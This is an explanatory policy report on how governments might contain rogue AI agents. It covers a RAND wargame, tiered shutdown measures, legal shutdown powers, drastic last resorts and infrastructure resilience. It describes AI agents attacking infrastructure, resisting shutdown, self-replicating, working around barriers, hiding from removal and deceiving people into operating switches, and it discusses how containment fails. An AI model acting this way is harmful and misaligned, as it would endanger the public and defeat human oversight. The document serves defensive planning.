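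### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that the American research organization RAND ran four times in 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the president's top national security advisers for two hours.

In the first half, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

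In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent had done it, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government can't easily prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so blaming the wrong party could rule out the response that was needed.

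The exercise gave its players the answer after a week. In July 2026, linking the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents took nine days, even though the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. An agent on stolen or rented hardware could take much longer to trace.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps are especially valuable in the first few days, when fear of another attack made the players favor more aggressive action.

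The players wanted three capabilities above all:

- **Fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks.** They wanted to know who owned the agents, whether the attack was an accident and how to counter it. Most of the experts work for AI companies, and much of the evidence would be on private networks.
- **Infrastructure that can survive an attack.** This included secure communications and backup systems for services such as finance, food and healthcare.
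- **A response plan written before the crisis.** It would cover how to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down.

The players thought the United States was poor at shutting down machines such as robots and industrial controls. They didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. The government would also need help from foreign manufacturers, which make many of the machines. Some players wanted physical off switches, because a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others worried about the risks to security and civil rights if the government could switch off so many products.

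They also disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

These findings show what informed people worry about, but not which responses would work. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled most of the rest. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, but in the scenario the agents had already spread almost everywhere. The players' view that a plan is needed is more convincing, because they raised it regardless of whom they blamed.

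In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how organizations would respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organizations commit to certain actions in advance, share procedures and have a permanent place to coordinate.

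### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a May 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, offers a response plan that separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, AI systems interact too quickly for people to keep up, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. An adversary works against the people trying to stop it.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are easy to reset and automatically cut off a system when it passes some limit. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have similar automatic shutdowns. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

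For adversaries, officials would choose each step deliberately and keep it in place until they had confirmed that it worked. If it didn't, they would move to a harsher one. The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalating measures for adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic off switches, speed limits on agents' decisions, human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
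| 1: serious limits on some infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across industries, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and data centers, with other countries' help |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm to people |

Automatic measures are mostly suitable for the lower classes because of false alarms. A circuit breaker that checks for trouble every minute and is wrong once in 100,000 checks will trip by mistake about five times a year. That would be a nuisance if each trip briefly paused an agent's work, but a disaster if each caused a national blackout.

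A "nuisance rogue" resists being shut down and could do real harm, but lacks the skill or access that would make it hard to contain. It belongs in Class 0, where the response can go as far as closing a single data center. A swarm is a population of modestly capable agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices and are hard to eliminate as a group. It would probably require Class 1 measures because closing any single facility would not stop it. Gruetzemacher expects few cases in between, since an incident that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to be confined to two or three.

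By this standard, even the July attack was mostly a Class 0 incident. About 700 agents took part, but they depended on OpenAI's computers, and nobody had to restrict a country's networks to stop them. Seventy agents running on scattered machines could have been harder to contain.

Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the machines the agents need. A swarm of capable models would be vulnerable because it needs data-center chips. A swarm that could run on home computers would be much harder to reach, and cutting off the big cloud companies might hurt their customers more than it hurt the swarm.

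Telling an accident from an adversary may also be difficult, and Gruetzemacher leaves that problem to future work. Indifferent agents don't fit neatly into either category. The agents in July weren't hostile to Hugging Face, but they still worked around barriers. A sensible rule would be to trip the circuit breaker first and treat the agents as adversaries if they try to get past it.

### Remove the agents before reconnecting

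Containment stops agents from acting freely but doesn't delete them. If officials restore the networks while some copies survive, the incident can start again, so Gruetzemacher wants the agents removed before anyone lifts containment.

Suppose a shutdown traps 1,000 agents and investigators delete 99% of them, leaving ten. If their number grows by 5% a day after the networks come back, there will be 1,000 again in about three months. If it doubles every day, there will be 1,000 in about a week. The survivors may also be the ones that hid best, and they may have learned from the first attempt.

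Removing agents is easy to get wrong, even with good access to the computers they run on. In July, OpenAI missed one version of the model behind the attack, although it had full control of its own computers. It stopped that version six days after reporting that all of them were shut down. A government trying to remove a swarm of agents would have much less control.

Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while investigators check them. Replacing the networks and computers would be the surest method, but few governments would try it because it is so expensive. Restoring one region at a time would limit the damage from any agents that survived, though an agent could wait until every region was back online before acting. Each day of containment does more harm, so officials will be under heavy pressure to declare success early.

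### Who can order a shutdown

Owners can usually act fastest. A developer can stop its own agents, and a cloud company can cut off a customer, as Modal did in July. Government powers matter when an owner refuses, can't be found or doesn't know that its machines are involved. These were the main ones in late 2026:

| Place | Who can act, and under which law | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
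| United States | The president, Communications Act of 1934 | Close wired communications facilities | Requires a war or a threat of war |
| United States | The energy secretary, Federal Power Act | Order emergency measures on the power grid | The president must first declare a grid emergency, and the measures must protect the grid |
| European Union | The European Commission, AI Act | Have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Doesn't reach copies outside the developer's control |
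| European Union | National regulators, AI Act | Order the withdrawal or recall of a risky AI system | Also depends on a company that can carry out the order |
| United Kingdom | A minister, through the regulator Ofcom, Communications Act 2003 | Suspend or restrict a communications network or service | Covers communications providers, not everyone who runs computers |
| United Kingdom | The government, Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Make temporary emergency regulations | They lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them |

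In the United States, whether a response is legal, as well as whether it is wise, could therefore depend on who is to blame. If China had launched the attack in the RAND exercise, the president could probably have used the wartime power over wired networks. It is much less clear whether a rogue agent with no country behind it can create a "threat of war".

The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The threat of a fine can put pressure on a reluctant company, but not on an escaped agent. Britain's emergency regulations are the most flexible of these powers, because they can apply to any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, whoever caused it.

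None of these powers extends to machines in another country. Gruetzemacher concludes that no country could manage a widely spread incident without help from other countries or violating their sovereignty. The RAND players came to a similar view and wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis.

### The last resorts

If agents had already spread around the world and threatened humanity, a government might consider much more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

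The most destructive is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground creates a burst of energy that can damage electronics below. The strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometers. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

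Even then, many of the targeted computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers are often solidly built. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could still cut off the agents' electricity, along with everyone else's. Other nuclear powers might take the explosions for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no single off switch. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

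- **Stopping the biggest networks from directing traffic.** This would require control of nearly all of them, and most are probably outside the United States.
- **Shutting down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.** American organizations run most of its central servers, but an agent could use the numbers directly.
- **Physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.** There are more than 1,000 of these, as well as hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic could still take other routes.

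Any of these would at best contain the agents. People would then have to find and remove them without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue agents. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly and use up the computing power the agents need. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the agents from machine to machine and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them for this purpose.

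| Last resort | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | It disables enough electronics, enough warheads are available, it hurts the AI more than it hurts people, and no nuclear power retaliates |
| Internet shutdown | The United States can quickly control the necessary networks or servers, and the agents can't communicate another way |
| Digital vermin | They spread and adapt fast enough to compete with the agents |
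| Hunter/killer AI | It can defeat the agents and still remain under human control |

The limits that keep a hunter under control could also make it lose to the rogue agents. But it would have a big advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue agents would have only the computers they could steal. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing agents after containment, when there is more time.

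Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important. This is a strong argument against waiting until agents have spread everywhere. It has little bearing on a small minority, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or isolating part of a network, which would matter most while rogue agents were few.

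The experts behind these plans are also connected. Vermeer helped write the report on the RAND exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication. Their agreement that governments are unprepared is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### Making failures survivable

Resilience means preparing essential services to keep working through an attack or shutdown and recover quickly afterward. For a water company, it could mean pumps that staff can run by hand, controls that can't be reached from the internet, spare parts and regular practice.

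Suppose a town's tanks hold one day's supply of water and an attack disables the pump controls. If the staff can get the pumps running by hand within 12 hours, nobody loses water. If they have never practiced and need three days, the town has no water for two of them. Practicing manual operation helps whether the cause is China, a rogue agent, a faulty update or the government's own decision to cut off the network.

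Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and argue it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend only on aligning models or restricting access to them. This reasoning applies to a misaligned minority of agents, because even excellent alignment work by one company does not align another company's agents.

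Resilience also makes containment easier to use. Suppose shutting down part of the network would cost $100 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in damage if the threat is real. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if officials think there is at least a 10% chance that the threat is real. If better backups cut the cost to $20 billion, the shutdown becomes worthwhile at 2%. Officials could then act before they were sure what was happening. Gruetzemacher adds that agents may be less likely to attempt a takeover if they expect people to be willing to carry out a shutdown.

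Jackson (2026) also makes an economic case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should care about what they gain from AI after paying for those incidents. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from AI but loses $300 billion to incidents, while a second gains $400 billion and loses $100 billion. Even if the second country starts two years later, its net gain by the end of the tenth year will be $2.4 trillion, compared with $2 trillion for the first.

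Each organization tends to spend too little on resilience because the benefits are spread so widely, according to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). A water company that installs manual controls pays the full cost, while hospitals, shops and households get much of the benefit. Public money or regulation is the obvious way to address this underspending.

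Simons and colleagues also raise the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who have to live with it. That is a fair criticism of a policy that relies on resilience alone. Governments could reduce the problem by requiring companies that deploy agents to help pay for the backups or to provide tools that let customers notice and recover from failures.

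### Can hardening keep up?

The main doubt about resilience is that there is too much to protect. If a country has 10,000 water and power companies and can harden 1,000 a year, 8,000 will still be exposed after two years. AI may also be adding to the work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe, and that replacing workers leaves fewer chances for a person to step in. Manual controls are also of little use if no one on staff remembers how to operate them.

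Pendleton and colleagues compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still haven't solved. They want safeguards installed now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Keeping a hand-operated valve is cheaper than putting one back after rebuilding the plant around an AI system.

Incomplete hardening may also fail against a very capable attacker that needs only one gap. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics and computation. For example, no software can operate a power switch that isn't connected to a computer. Gruetzemacher builds on this idea and wants every large power system to have a physical shutdown under human control.

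An AI could still persuade somebody to operate the switch, but that is much riskier than sending a command. If it had to deceive five people and each had an even chance of noticing, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. The harder problem is that defenders need a complete list of the ways an AI could make itself impossible to stop. Gruetzemacher thinks drawing one up would take many experts and significant resources, and isn't sure which organization could manage it.

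*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence that was trying to do harm would also be protected against criminals, hostile governments or a company using an obedient superintelligence. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten human survival. The prospect of such protection is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify releasing dangerous models before the protection exists.

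Partial hardening is worth paying for against agents of modest capability. If half of a country's water companies can run by hand, an attack on all of them leaves half as many towns without water, and repair crews can concentrate on those. The companies that serve the most people and have the fewest alternatives should therefore be hardened first.
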